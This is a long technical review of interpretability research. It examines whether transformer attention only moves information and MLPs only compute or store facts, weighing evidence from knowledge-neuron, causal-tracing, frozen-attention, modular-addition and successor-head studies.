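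The claim about knowledge neurons is supported by much less evidence. Balogh applied the scoring method of Dai and colleagues to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to the routing circuit, and many of the same neurons appeared for nearly every prompt, which would be odd if each neuron stored a particular fact. Switching off the 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 points on average.

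That last result is hard to reconcile with the method, because by the formula above, switching off a neuron with a high positive score alone should lower the answer's probability. Either the selection included neurons with large negative scores, or the neurons affect each other strongly. Dai and colleagues also kept only neurons that recurred across rewordings of a fact, a step absent from Balogh's description of the test. They studied BERT, and Balogh leaves the question open for that model.

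Balogh also tested, on 160 prompts, whether the last MLP's own contribution favored the correct answer. The correct token ranked in the top ten for only 18 prompts, mostly phrases with few possible endings, such as "300,000 km per second". Balogh concludes that factual information reaches this MLP through attention, and that ROME changes routing decisions rather than stored facts.

The conclusion about ROME does not follow, because ROME edits middle layers at the subject, whereas Balogh studied the last layer. The account by Geva and colleagues also predicts that attention will have delivered the answer by then. An earlier MLP could have written the answer at the subject before an attention head copied it. The study gives reason to doubt that high-scoring neurons near the output are storage sites, but it has no bearing on whether earlier MLPs store facts.

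### One kind of prompt

Nearly all of these experiments use short statements with a known subject, a relation and a one-word answer that the model gets right. Intervening on such prompts can establish that a component contributes to recall. An attention head that turns "Germany" into "Berlin" is therefore evidence against the view that attention only moves information in that model. But this result doesn't show what the head does in computer code or in a conversation, or how much of its capacity is used for capitals.

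What an experiment can detect also depends on which words it corrupts. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject and leaves the relation intact. A relation head that promotes countries for any subject gives almost the same output in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring that output changes almost nothing, even if the model can't answer without the head. To find it, one would have to corrupt the words "in the country of" as well. Chughtai and colleagues raise a similar objection to measuring only the difference in score between the right answer and a wrong one of the same type, because a head that promotes "Italy" and "Spain" equally doesn't change that difference.

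Results from one family of models may not carry over to another. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) intervened on attention and MLPs in several families. Early MLPs were again key to recalling facts in GPT-based models, but in Qwen-based models the facts were concentrated more in attention than in the MLPs.

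## How the claims became a default assumption

By the end of 2022, writers introducing transformers could draw on both the circuits framework and the factual recall experiments. Many later introductions present the division between attention and MLPs as part of how a transformer works, and some leave out the limits that the original researchers stated. Designers of research tools have since adopted a similar division, but they did so for practical reasons and acknowledged what it leaves out.

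### Attention as information flow

In the December 2022 blog post *Some intuitions about transformers*, Arora proposed thinking of attention as information flow, in which a head works out what information needs to go where and moves it. The key difference, Arora wrote, is that "MLPs do not move information around". Arora opens the post by warning that some of its ideas are "hard to empirically verify and may be pure speculation".

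Arora also questioned how different attention and MLPs are, suggesting that an MLP does the same thing as a head's value and output matrices, except that the ReLU can also discard information. The post ends by comparing a transformer to a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of instructions. In this comparison, the vectors at the token positions are the tape, attention is the instruction table, and MLPs change one place on the tape. The instruction table determines what a Turing machine computes, so in this comparison attention does much of the computing.

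Thinking in terms of information flow helped Arora explain why a one-layer model has no induction heads. The explanation is correct, but it needs only the position claim. Arora also reasoned that a 12-layer model can select what to move only 12 times, and guessed that adding layers would help more than adding heads. The post doesn't test this prediction on trained models.

Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* contains the full slogan. The glossary is undated, but AXRP introduced Nanda in February 2023 as someone producing resources to help build the field. The glossary refers readers to the circuits paper, which Nanda co-wrote, for a deeper treatment of attention. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, an April 2024 review, lists several of Nanda's write-ups among the most accessible introductions to the subject.

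In the glossary, Nanda writes that "intuitively", attention layers move information between positions and MLP layers then process it non-linearly. The next entry states that only attention layers can move information between positions. Nanda doesn't present the second statement as proof of the first, but a newcomer has only the word "intuitively" to distinguish the intuition about what the layers do from the fact about their architecture.

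Elsewhere in the glossary, Nanda describes attention as doing more than moving information. A head consists of "two computations", one for how much to take from each position and one for what to take. For example, a head could pass on the fact that a position holds the end of the sentence's subject, but not what the subject is. After offering an intuition for layer normalisation, Nanda adds that "this kind of intuition can easily be total BS".

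### Communication and computation

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, taught the same division in different words in his video lecture *Let's build GPT* (17 January 2023). He writes a small transformer in the lecture and trains it on Shakespeare. He calls attention "a communication mechanism" between tokens and describes the MLP as a computation applied to each token separately. Once the tokens have gathered data from one another, he says, "they need to think on that data individually".

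The lecture builds the model one part at a time and reports the loss on held-out text after each step. Splitting one attention head into four smaller ones lowered the loss from about 2.4 to 2.28, and adding a simple MLP lowered it to 2.24. Further changes, including residual connections and a wider MLP, brought it to 2.08. Each addition helped this model, but the lower loss doesn't establish that the MLP helped by processing the information from the heads, because a new trainable layer can improve predictions in many ways.

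Karpathy was teaching people to build a transformer, and "communication" and "computation" describe the design well for that purpose, because tokens interact only in the attention half of each block. Communication in the lecture also involves more than copying. Each token keeps a private vector and computes a separate value vector to share with the others, and the attention weights depend on the text. In Karpathy's example, a vowel might attend to consonants earlier in the text. But calling only one phase "computation" suggests that the other doesn't compute, which Karpathy never claims. The further reading listed with the video includes the original transformer paper and the GPT-3 paper, neither of which investigated what trained heads and MLPs do.

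Several later texts credit Karpathy with the idea, so his influence on them is documented. *Attention Graph*, a Chinese blog post from November 2023, lists among his key concepts the idea that attention is communication between tokens and the MLP is computation inside each token. In *The block for communication followed by computation*, Breno calls this the great principle behind the transformer block. *The Transformer Block*, a set of study notes, quotes the phrase next to code from the lecture. A programming notebook from Tufts University describes itself as "heavily inspired by" the lecture and mostly the same. The lecture has therefore reached into teaching, though the notebook's users may not all learn the slogan.

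Texts that make the claim without mentioning Karpathy sometimes word it more strongly. Oakland University's *Transformer Block*, an interactive demonstration, notes that the MLP processes each token independently and adds that "this is where 'thinking' happens!" The MLP processes tokens independently whatever its weights are, but the remark about thinking is a claim about what training produces. The remark resembles Karpathy's talk of thinking, though the resemblance doesn't prove that it came from him.

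Short definitions are harder to judge. *Understanding LLMs*, an introduction posted on an online forum, states, "Attention heads move information between token positions." The *Glossary* of an online book on interpretability defines attention as a mechanism that routes information between positions. Both are correct if they describe what the architecture allows, but they are empirical claims if they describe what heads mainly do. A reader can't tell from the definition alone which is meant.

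### Eiffel, tower and Michael Jordan

Sanderson and Sun (2024) use an image similar to Karpathy's in *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, part of a series of lessons from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. Vectors "communicate with each other" in the attention block but "don't talk to each other" in the MLP. However, they also write that the attention block works out which words matter to the meaning of others and "how exactly those meanings should be updated", so attention does some of the transforming in their account.

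A week later, Sanderson and Sun (2024) illustrated this in *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* with the word "tower". If "Eiffel" comes just before it, attention might move the vector for "tower" towards directions associated with Paris, France and things made of iron. The head's value matrix determines how one word should adjust another. In this example, attention seems to do something much like recalling facts about the Eiffel Tower. But in the GPT-2 XL experiments on factual recall, early MLPs supplied most of the properties that appeared at the subject, so the example may credit attention with too much. Sanderson and Sun only ask readers to imagine this case, and they say they made up their main example, in which adjectives update nouns. They write that the real behaviour of a head is "much harder to parse".

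The lesson on MLPs, *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), followed in August. Sanderson and Sun begin with Google DeepMind's work on athletes and their sports. They report its general conclusion that facts "seem to be stored" in MLPs and add that nobody had a full explanation of how.

Sanderson and Sun then construct a neuron that stores one fact. It computes a logical AND in the same way as the umbrella neuron, so it is active for a vector that contains both the first name Michael and the last name Jordan, but not for Michael Phelps or Alexis Jordan. When active, it adds a direction for basketball. The construction works only if an attention head has already brought "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", which they state as an assumption.

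The DeepMind results support the lesson's main claim for one kind of fact in one model, but the researchers couldn't trace the lookup to particular neurons like the one in the lesson. Sanderson and Sun acknowledge that single neurons very rarely represent one clean feature, and they explain how a model might spread many features over the same neurons.

The lesson also mentions a weaker reason to expect facts in MLPs. MLPs hold about 116 billion of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, and Sanderson and Sun report "a common thought" that this provides extra room for facts. Arora similarly writes that MLPs account for 80% of the arithmetic in OPT-175B, a large language model. Both figures reflect sizes that engineers chose before training.

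A shorter 3Blue1Brown lesson describes the MLP as giving the model extra capacity to store patterns. *Intro to Machine Learning* (Shen, 2025), an MIT lecture from April 2025, uses a video edited from 3Blue1Brown. But the clip is about how words become vectors, so it isn't evidence that the course adopted the channel's account of attention and MLPs.

### What the citations support

Readers can expect review articles to cite evidence for the roles they assign. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* contains a typical version of the slogan, but its overview also describes attention as determining which feature is most relevant in a given context, which involves more than moving information.

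Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the most careful version in their long survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They write that attention modules "primarily route, aggregate, and compose information across token positions", whereas MLPs "often perform feature transformation and factual knowledge retrieval". The words "primarily" and "often" allow for heads that transform information and MLPs that do something else. "Aggregate" and "compose" also allow for attention combining information, which the plain slogan does not.

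For attention, the review cites Olsson and colleagues on induction heads and a study by Wang and colleagues of the prompts about John and Mary. For MLPs, it cites the 2020 key-value study and the causal tracing by Meng and colleagues. All four studied trained models, so the review's claims about function do not rest on the architecture. The studies show that some heads find and copy tokens, that many MLP neurons respond to recognisable patterns, and that middle MLPs contribute to recalling facts. None of them measured what share of the heads' total work is routing, which would be needed to justify the word "primarily".

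The passage leaves out contrary evidence from a 2023 study, in which Geva and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J whose own weights link subjects to their properties. Mor Geva, who led that work and the key-value study, is one of the review's senior advisers. The omission matters because, in the next sentence, the review recommends "this functional separation" as a way to analyse routing, transformation and storage more locally. A few paragraphs later, the review states that MLP blocks "primarily transform and generate internal features", where it had earlier written "often".

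Barez and colleagues are more cautious in their section on the limits of the field. They say that explaining an MLP as retrieving facts about Paris may be true but incomplete, because causal tracing can identify one pathway and miss others. They also cite Hase and colleagues' finding that locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. A reader who consults only the description of transformer components will miss both warnings.

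The table compares the main texts. Its fourth column records whether each text cites the fact that only attention connects positions as support for a claim about what the components do.

| Date | Text | Caution in the wording | Position claim as support? | Did the cited work test the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Arora | Warns of possible speculation | Partly, but then likens MLPs to attention | No test cited |
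| Undated | *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* | "Intuitively" | Stated next to the slogan, not offered as proof | Partly: the circuits paper found copying heads but barely studied MLPs |
| January 2023 | Karpathy | None, but mainly describes the design | Yes | No |
| November 2023 | *Attention Graph* | None | Yes | No: it credits Karpathy |
| April 2024 | Sanderson and Sun, on attention | Calls its main example made up | No: attention also calculates updates | No: the transformer paper supplies only the formula |
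| August 2024 | Sanderson and Sun, on MLPs | "Seem to be stored" | No | Yes, for athletes' sports in one model |
| Undated | Oakland University | None | Yes | No source given with the claim |
| 2026 | Barez and colleagues | "Primarily" and "often" | No | Partly: for certain heads, MLPs and tasks |

Writers tend to drop the qualifications when they reduce the idea to a single line, as in a definition, a code comment or a label on a diagram. The qualifications did not simply disappear over time, since two of the clearest warnings are in the earliest text in the table and the lesson from August 2024.

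### Features as nodes, attention as wiring

*Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, builds a similar division into a method that many researchers now use to trace how a model arrives at an answer. The method is meant to produce a graph for a single prompt, showing which features influenced which others on the way to the next token.

The method first replaces the MLPs. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP, but Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Like a neuron, each feature $s$ has a coefficient $c_s$, which says how active it is, and a vector that it writes. Leaving out biases, the imitation of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is

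$$\hat{m}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell}\; \sum_{s \text{ in } \ell'} c_s\, v_s^{\ell' \to \ell}.$$

Training pushes this sum to match the real MLP output and penalises the use of many features at once. The match is imperfect, so for each prompt the method adds the difference back as an "error" term. The method then runs the original model on the prompt, records the attention patterns and normalisation factors, and treats them as constants.

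With those held fixed, features influence one another linearly. Suppose feature $s$ is active at position $j$ and writes $v_s$, and a later feature $t$ at position $i$ has the key $k_t$. The contribution that passes through head $h$ is

$$c_s \, A^h_{ij}\, \big(k_t \cdot W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big).$$

An edge in the graph is the sum of all such contributions, including those that pass through several heads in turn. If the two features are at the same position, the sum also includes the direct contribution.

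In the umbrella sentence, a feature for rain gear might be active at "umbrella" with $c_s = 2$. If a head at "got" gives that position a weight of 0.7 and the last factor is 0.5, the feature contributes $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.7$ to a feature for getting wet. If replacing "forgot" with "packed" lowered the weight on "umbrella" to 0.2, the contribution would fall to 0.2, so "forgot" matters a great deal. However, its influence comes from changing the attention pattern, which the graph treats as a constant, so no edge represents it.

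The resulting graph closely matches the slogan. Apart from the input tokens, error terms and possible outputs, every node comes from the replacement for the MLPs, and attention appears only in the edges. A head can still transform what it carries, because the edge includes $W_O W_V$, but this is easy to overlook in the graph. If a head's weights turn "Germany" into "Berlin", the graph can show a strong arrow from a Germany feature to a Berlin feature. The arrow doesn't show that the head supplied the fact, and it combines the contributions of all the heads along the way.

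One can use this design without believing that attention only moves information. Ameisen and colleagues gave practical reasons for it. Features are easier to interpret than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Transcoders also bridge the MLP's non-linearity, and fixed attention patterns make the remaining influences linear, so one can divide a feature's input exactly among its sources. They acknowledged that the method does not explain how the model computes its attention patterns, so a graph can miss the interesting part of a computation. They also cautioned that the replacement may reach the same output by a different mechanism.

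The method is now common enough to shape how reviewers describe the field. Barez and colleagues write that studies of how a model answers a particular prompt usually decompose MLP outputs into interpretable units and trace the connections between them. Research on which components support a general ability treats attention heads and MLP layers more evenly, since a circuit can include either.

### Putting attention scores back

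Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed the missing part. Their method uses the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two vectors. If one writes the residual streams at both positions as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{s \text{ at } i}\; \sum_{t \text{ at } j} c_s\, c_t\, \big(v_s^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_t\big).$$

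Each term measures how much one feature at the reading position and one feature at the source together raise or lower the score. These terms leave out normalisation and anything the features don't capture.

The team's question about the end of the Second World War, where the original graph couldn't show why the model had attended to option B, illustrates what this adds. Suppose a feature for needing an answer has a coefficient of 2, a "correct answer" feature at B has a coefficient of 3, and their interaction is 0.5 after scaling. The pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score for B. If the scores for A and C are zero, softmax gives B a weight of

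$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 2} \approx 0.91.$$

In the earlier kind of graph, 0.91 would appear inside an edge without explanation. The sum over pairs traces it to a match between two features, so the graph also explains the attention to B.

The decomposition stops at the scores, but softmax then compares each score with all the others, so a complete explanation must also cover why the model did not attend more to A or C. Barez and colleagues list this work alongside induction heads as an example of a circuit, so it has begun to enter the standard account. The same passage still describes decomposing MLP outputs as the usual approach.

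### A first approximation

The best argument for the slogan is that it makes the position claim easy to remember. Someone programming a transformer learns which layer needs access to the other tokens, and someone studying a behaviour that depends on distant text learns that at least one attention head must be involved, which is always true in a standard model. Arora's account of induction heads shows that the position claim is enough to explain a real finding. The claim that MLPs transform information also has some experimental support, at least where models recall facts about a subject.

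The objection is that the slogan also leads researchers to assume there are places they needn't look. The history of the field only partly supports this, because the available methods explain what researchers chose to study better than the slogan does. The slogan would have led researchers who wanted to understand computation to start with MLPs, but Elhage and colleagues started with attention because they had made little progress on MLPs. Once transcoders made MLPs easier to study, much of the work shifted to them, and researchers held attention fixed.

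Evidence of the slogan's influence is clearer in research on stored knowledge, where the half about MLPs shaped what people tested or built in two cases. Dai and colleagues started from the key-value reading of MLPs and searched for knowledge neurons only in MLPs, so their experiments could not have found a fact stored in an attention head. *Graph Memory Transformer* cites the same reading as a reason to replace the MLP with an explicit memory.

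Some researchers still tested the assumption that attention moves information and MLPs transform it. Geva and colleagues found factual links in attention heads by examining the heads' own weights, a technique they took from the circuits framework. By intervening on both attention and MLPs, a study of Qwen-based models found that recall depended more on attention. The assumption therefore does the most harm when a tool or an experiment covers only one component, because the results can't show that the other was doing the same job.

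A more accurate version for teaching would be hardly any longer. Kamath and colleagues write that attention layers "conditionally move and process" information between positions. "Conditionally" refers to the choice of source, "process" refers to what the head does to the content, and "between positions" keeps the one difference between attention and MLPs that the architecture guarantees.

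## Later experiments that test the division of labour

Most of the texts that popularised the slogan did not test it. Several groups have since tested it on trained models. Some froze or removed one component and trained the rest, and others analysed a model that had learned a task with a known solution. The slogan raises three separate questions, whose answers don't always agree: what a component can do with suitable weights, what it learns to do in a small model trained on one task, and what it does in a large language model.

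### Frozen and random attention

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*, trained small transformers of the Llama type while leaving some weights at their random starting values. (Yihe Dong had also led the 2021 work on rank collapse.) They compared a fully trained model with three variants:

- In Frozen-QK, the query and key matrices stay random.
- In Frozen-MLP, the MLP matrices stay random.
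- In MixiT, short for Mixing Transformer, each attention pattern is a random matrix that is the same for every text.

In Frozen-QK, training can still change where a head attends, because it changes the vectors that the random matrices multiply. In MixiT, neither training nor the input text affects the attention pattern.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
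| Telling positive from negative reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Looking up a value among up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (log perplexity, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Predicting educational web text (log perplexity) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Memorising random pairs (bits per trainable parameter) | 2.98 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

In the lookup task, the model reads a list of keys and values, then one of the keys again, and has to output the matching value. The position it should attend to changes from text to text, so MixiT fails. The model with frozen MLPs scored 100%, so it is fair to say that "attention retrieves" in this task.

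A fixed random mixture of positions was enough for MixiT to handle addition and sentiment, which leaves the rest of the computation to the MLPs, the value matrices and the embeddings. MixiT comes close to a model in which attention only mixes positions and MLPs do the computing, and it adds ten-digit numbers perfectly. This shows only that addition doesn't require text-dependent attention, and an ordinary transformer might still use it.

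In language modelling, freezing the queries and keys raised perplexity by about a third on Wikipedia text and by 12% on the web text, if the reported figures are natural logarithms. Frozen-QK also learned induction heads, by adapting the vectors to the random matrices, so a head can find the right token even when its own query and key weights are untrained. However, as the lists in the lookup task grew longer, Frozen-QK got worse sooner than the models with trained attention.

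For the memorisation task, Dong and colleagues used 262,144 random pairs, so a model could succeed only by storing them. Freezing the MLPs reduced storage from 2.98 to 1.13 bits per trainable parameter. (One paragraph of the paper attributes this figure to Frozen-QK, which contradicts the paper's own summary and conclusions.) Freezing the MLPs also removes most of the trainable parameters in the layers, so total storage must have fallen by a larger factor. MLPs therefore did most of the memorising, but the trained attention weights and embeddings evidently stored something too. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* proposes that, on such tasks, attention makes different sequences linearly separable and the MLP turns the result into a prediction.

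The September 2025 version of the paper has a different title, *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, and adds a theorem that transformers with frozen queries and keys are still universal approximators. The new title is better because the experiments did not find the clean division stated in the old one. Retrieval clearly needed flexible attention, MLPs had a larger but not exclusive role in memorisation, and on several tasks it made little difference whether attention learned anything.

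### Which layer learns the generic answer

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) trained all the components together and examined which of them learned which kind of pattern. Freezing a component, by contrast, shows what the others can do without it.

After "Madrid is located in", both "the" and "Spain" are reasonable continuations. "The" often follows "in" whatever the text is about, while predicting "Spain" depends on the earlier word "Madrid". The researchers called the first kind of prediction a distributional association and the second in-context reasoning. By their definition, in-context reasoning depends on several tokens, so it needs attention, the only component that moves information between token positions. The definition doesn't determine where the model learns the distributional association, because both attention and MLPs could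 store it.

One experiment used a small task in which two kinds of pattern compete. Each sequence contains a trigger token several times. Half the time, the trigger is followed by a target token, which stays the same within a sequence but differs between sequences. The other half of the time, it is followed by a noise token, which is the same in all sequences. The sequence ends with a trigger, and the model must predict the next token. To predict the target, it must look back and find what followed the earlier triggers, but to predict the noise token, it only has to know that the last token is a trigger.

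The trained two-layer transformer predicted noise about half the time, as it should. When Chen and colleagues removed the second layer's MLP, the model predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98. The second attention layer attended to triggers followed by the target and avoided those followed by noise. So in this model, the MLP stored the generic association and attention retrieved the answer from the context.

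Their explanation concerns the first steps of training. They simplified the model to one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, both starting at zero. Let $N$ be the number of ordinary tokens and $\alpha$ the probability of noise after a trigger. The argument has three steps:

1. The feed-forward layer always receives the same input at the end of a sequence, the trigger. Across sequences, the correct output is the noise token with probability $\alpha$ and any particular target with probability $(1-\alpha)/N$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $N = 65$, that is 0.5 against less than 0.008, so the first update pushes strongly towards noise.
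2. At zero, the query and key matrices receive no gradient, and the head averages over the whole text. The value matrix sees the trigger only as a small part of that average, so its signal is weaker.
3. Once the feed-forward layer has learned the noise, the gradient on the queries and keys favours attending to a trigger followed by a target over a trigger followed by noise.

After one update with learning rates $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$, the two layers raise the noise token's score above the others by about

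$$\underbrace{\eta_f\, \alpha}_{\text{feed-forward}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\eta_v\, \alpha / N}_{\text{attention}}.$$

A larger learning rate for attention could make up the difference, but attention would then need a number of examples proportional to $N$ to distinguish the signal from chance, while the feed-forward layer needs far fewer.

The feed-forward layer in this proof is linear, so its advantage doesn't come from being better at computation. It learns the association first because it reads the last token directly, without averaging in the rest of the text. The division of labour therefore comes from the wiring and the speed of learning. It isn't inevitable, since when Chen and colleagues trained a model with no feed-forward layers, the value matrix in attention stored the noise association, in a direction separate from the one for the correct answers.

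The proof covers only the start of training in a simplified model, but Pythia-1B, a real language model, learned in the same order. It began to predict "the" after about 10 training steps but could not pick out the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary until about step 2,000. To test where the generic word came from, the researchers used a method by Sharma and colleagues that keeps only the strongest directions in an MLP's weight matrix. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", the method reduced the probability of "the" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300.

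On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the benefit was less consistent. With one worked example in the prompt, trimming an MLP raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1%. With the usual eight examples, Phi-3's accuracy fell slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B lost about two points. If late MLPs held only generic associations, trimming them should not hurt at all. The Madrid example contrasts two memorised things as much as it contrasts memory with reasoning, because "Spain" is itself a stored fact. The experiments on factual recall suggest that earlier MLPs help supply it.

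### Facts in the value matrix

Small models seem to store facts mostly in MLPs, but attention can store them too. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved how many facts attention can store.

Their starting point is a single matrix. Give every input token $x$ a random vector $e_x$ of length 1 and every output token a random vector $u$ of length 1. To store the association from $x$ to $f(x)$ for all $N$ inputs, add up one product per fact:

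$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top.$$

Multiplying by the vector for a particular input $y$ gives

$$W e_y = u_{f(y)} + \sum_{x \neq y} (e_x \cdot e_y)\, u_{f(x)}.$$

The first term is the right answer, with a score of 1. The sum is interference from the other facts. Random vectors in $d$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each of the other facts changes a wrong answer's score by about $1/d$, up or down, and together they change it by about $\sqrt{N}/d$. With $d = 768$ and 10,000 facts, that is 0.13. The interference stays small as long as $N$ is well below $d^2$, the number of entries in the matrix, so the number of facts a matrix can store grows almost in proportion to its size.

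A fact usually has a subject and a relation, as in "France" and "capital". In the task that Nichani and colleagues studied, these two tokens are hidden among irrelevant ones, and the model has to give the answer at the end. Two attention heads and no MLP are enough for a small version:

1. The first head, at the last position, has queries and keys that match only subjects, so it attends to "France". The second matches only relations and attends to "capital".
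2. The first head's OV matrix maps "France" to the sum of the vectors for all stored answers about France, here "Paris" and "French".
3. The second head's OV matrix maps "capital" to the sum of the vectors for all capitals, here "Paris" and "Berlin".
4. Both heads add their output to the residual stream, and the model picks the token with the highest score.

| | "Paris" | "French" | "Berlin" | "German" |
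|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head that reads "France" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Head that reads "capital" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The OV matrices store every fact in this example. Neither head copies what it attends to, and neither is enough to determine the answer alone. Their scores add up in the same way as those of the subject and relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia.

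For the full task, they proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question if the number of either its attention parameters or its MLP parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, so the model can trade one kind of storage for the other. Their experiments showed the same trade-off. Other work also finds that attention alone can memorise. *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (2023) proves that the number of examples a single attention layer can memorise grows with its number of heads. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) reports that accuracy rose linearly with the number of parameters in an attention-only model, but not in a model of equal size that had one head and an MLP.

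These results rule out the argument that facts must be in MLPs because attention can't store them. They don't show where training puts facts when a model has both components. The proof about training by Nichani and colleagues covers a single simplified head. That head first learns to give any answer that fits the relation, such as any capital, and only later learns to use the subject.

### Multiplying with attention

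Modular addition, or clock arithmetic, is a cleaner test of whether attention takes part in a calculation than storing facts, which is still a kind of lookup. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this kind of addition with 59 numbers instead of 12.

Many such models learn to represent each number as a point on a circle. If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the number $a$ becomes $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. One way to add two numbers is to add their angles, using the identities

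$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

On the 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, so their coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The identities give (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°, which is 1 on the clock. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm.

It requires multiplying something that depends on $a$ by something that depends on $b$, and attention can do that. A head's output is an attention weight times the content it reads, and the weight may depend on a different token from the content. Suppose a head at $b$ gives $a$ the weight $(1 + \cos wb)/2$ and reads $\cos wa$ there. It then delivers

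$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos wa + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos wa \cos wb,$$

and the second term is one of the products in the identity. A head with a frozen attention pattern couldn't produce it.

The other algorithm, called the pizza, does not need this product. It averages the two points and finds which slice of the circle the midpoint lies in. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which is at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30° again. An MLP can do the doubling approximately with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The models compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

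Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention pattern was constant. The model with constant attention can only add the two vectors before the MLP, and its outputs fit the pizza. When they isolated one of its circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the model's scores, compared with 75.4% for the clock formula. Changing $a$ and changing $b$ also had almost the same effect on that model's scores, which is expected if only their average matters. In the ordinary transformer the effects differed, which fits the clock.

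They then trained models whose attention blended a constant pattern with the learned one in varying proportions. With mostly constant attention, the models tended to learn the pizza, and above a certain proportion of learned attention they switched to the clock. Wider models switched at a higher proportion. On this reading, the slogan describes the pizza well, since attention only mixes positions and the MLP computes, but it describes the clock badly. Whether the slogan fits therefore depends on how the network is set up, even though the task is the same and all the models solve it perfectly. However, only about a third of their one-layer models used circles at all, so there are other solutions that neither account covers.

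Later work disputes how different the two algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds the same abstract procedure in both kinds of model, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from several remainders. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied groups of neurons together across hundreds of circuits and concluded that models with constant and with trainable attention implement the same algorithm. If that is right, the trained attention in these models may contribute much less than the clock account suggests.

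The original analysis of the clock, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), also gave MLPs an important role. Nanda and colleagues found $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$ in the MLP's activations. So it is safer to say that attention can supply the products, and may do so in some small models, than to say that it performs the addition.

In GPT-J, a large language model, attention heads seem mostly to move information and MLPs mostly to transform it when the model does addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) studied ordinary addition in this model, which represents numbers as helices, curves that combine circles with a straight line. A small set of heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18, helped by a few heads, then turn them into a helix for $a+b$, and later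 MLPs convert it into an answer. The paper also calls this the clock algorithm, but here MLPs do most of the combining. The evidence includes patching of individual components, so it doesn't rest on the resemblance to the small models. It supports both the transport claim and the computation claim well, but only for one task in one model, and even there some heads help compute the sum.

### Successor heads

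In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) gave clear evidence that attention heads in larger models can also transform information. They found heads that promote "Tuesday" when given "Monday", or "February" when given "January". They tested tokens from eight kinds of ordered list, including numbers, letters, days and months, and called a head a successor head if it ranked the next item highest within its list for more than half of the tokens. Such heads occur in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

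To find them, they calculated what a head would promote if it attended to a given token:

$$W_U\, W_O W_V\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

This is the table that Elhage and colleagues used for one-layer models, except that the token's embedding first passes through the model's first MLP, because that MLP's output is closer to what later heads read. The MLP therefore contributes to the result, and one could suspect that it does the counting.

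An analysis of one head in Pythia-1.4B makes that unlikely. Gould and colleagues broke the MLP's output into features and found ten that indicate the last digit of a number. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "2", "32", "February" and "twelve". The MLP's output therefore still represents the current item. When they applied the head's OV matrix to the feature for a digit, the result promoted numbers ending in the next digit, so the step from one item to the next happens in the head.

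They also changed the head's answer by editing its input. When they subtracted the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head promoted "eighth". Edits towards a higher digit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29, but in only 53% for months. Edits towards a lower digit mostly failed, and the features did not work for days or letters. The ten features are therefore only part of how the head represents order.

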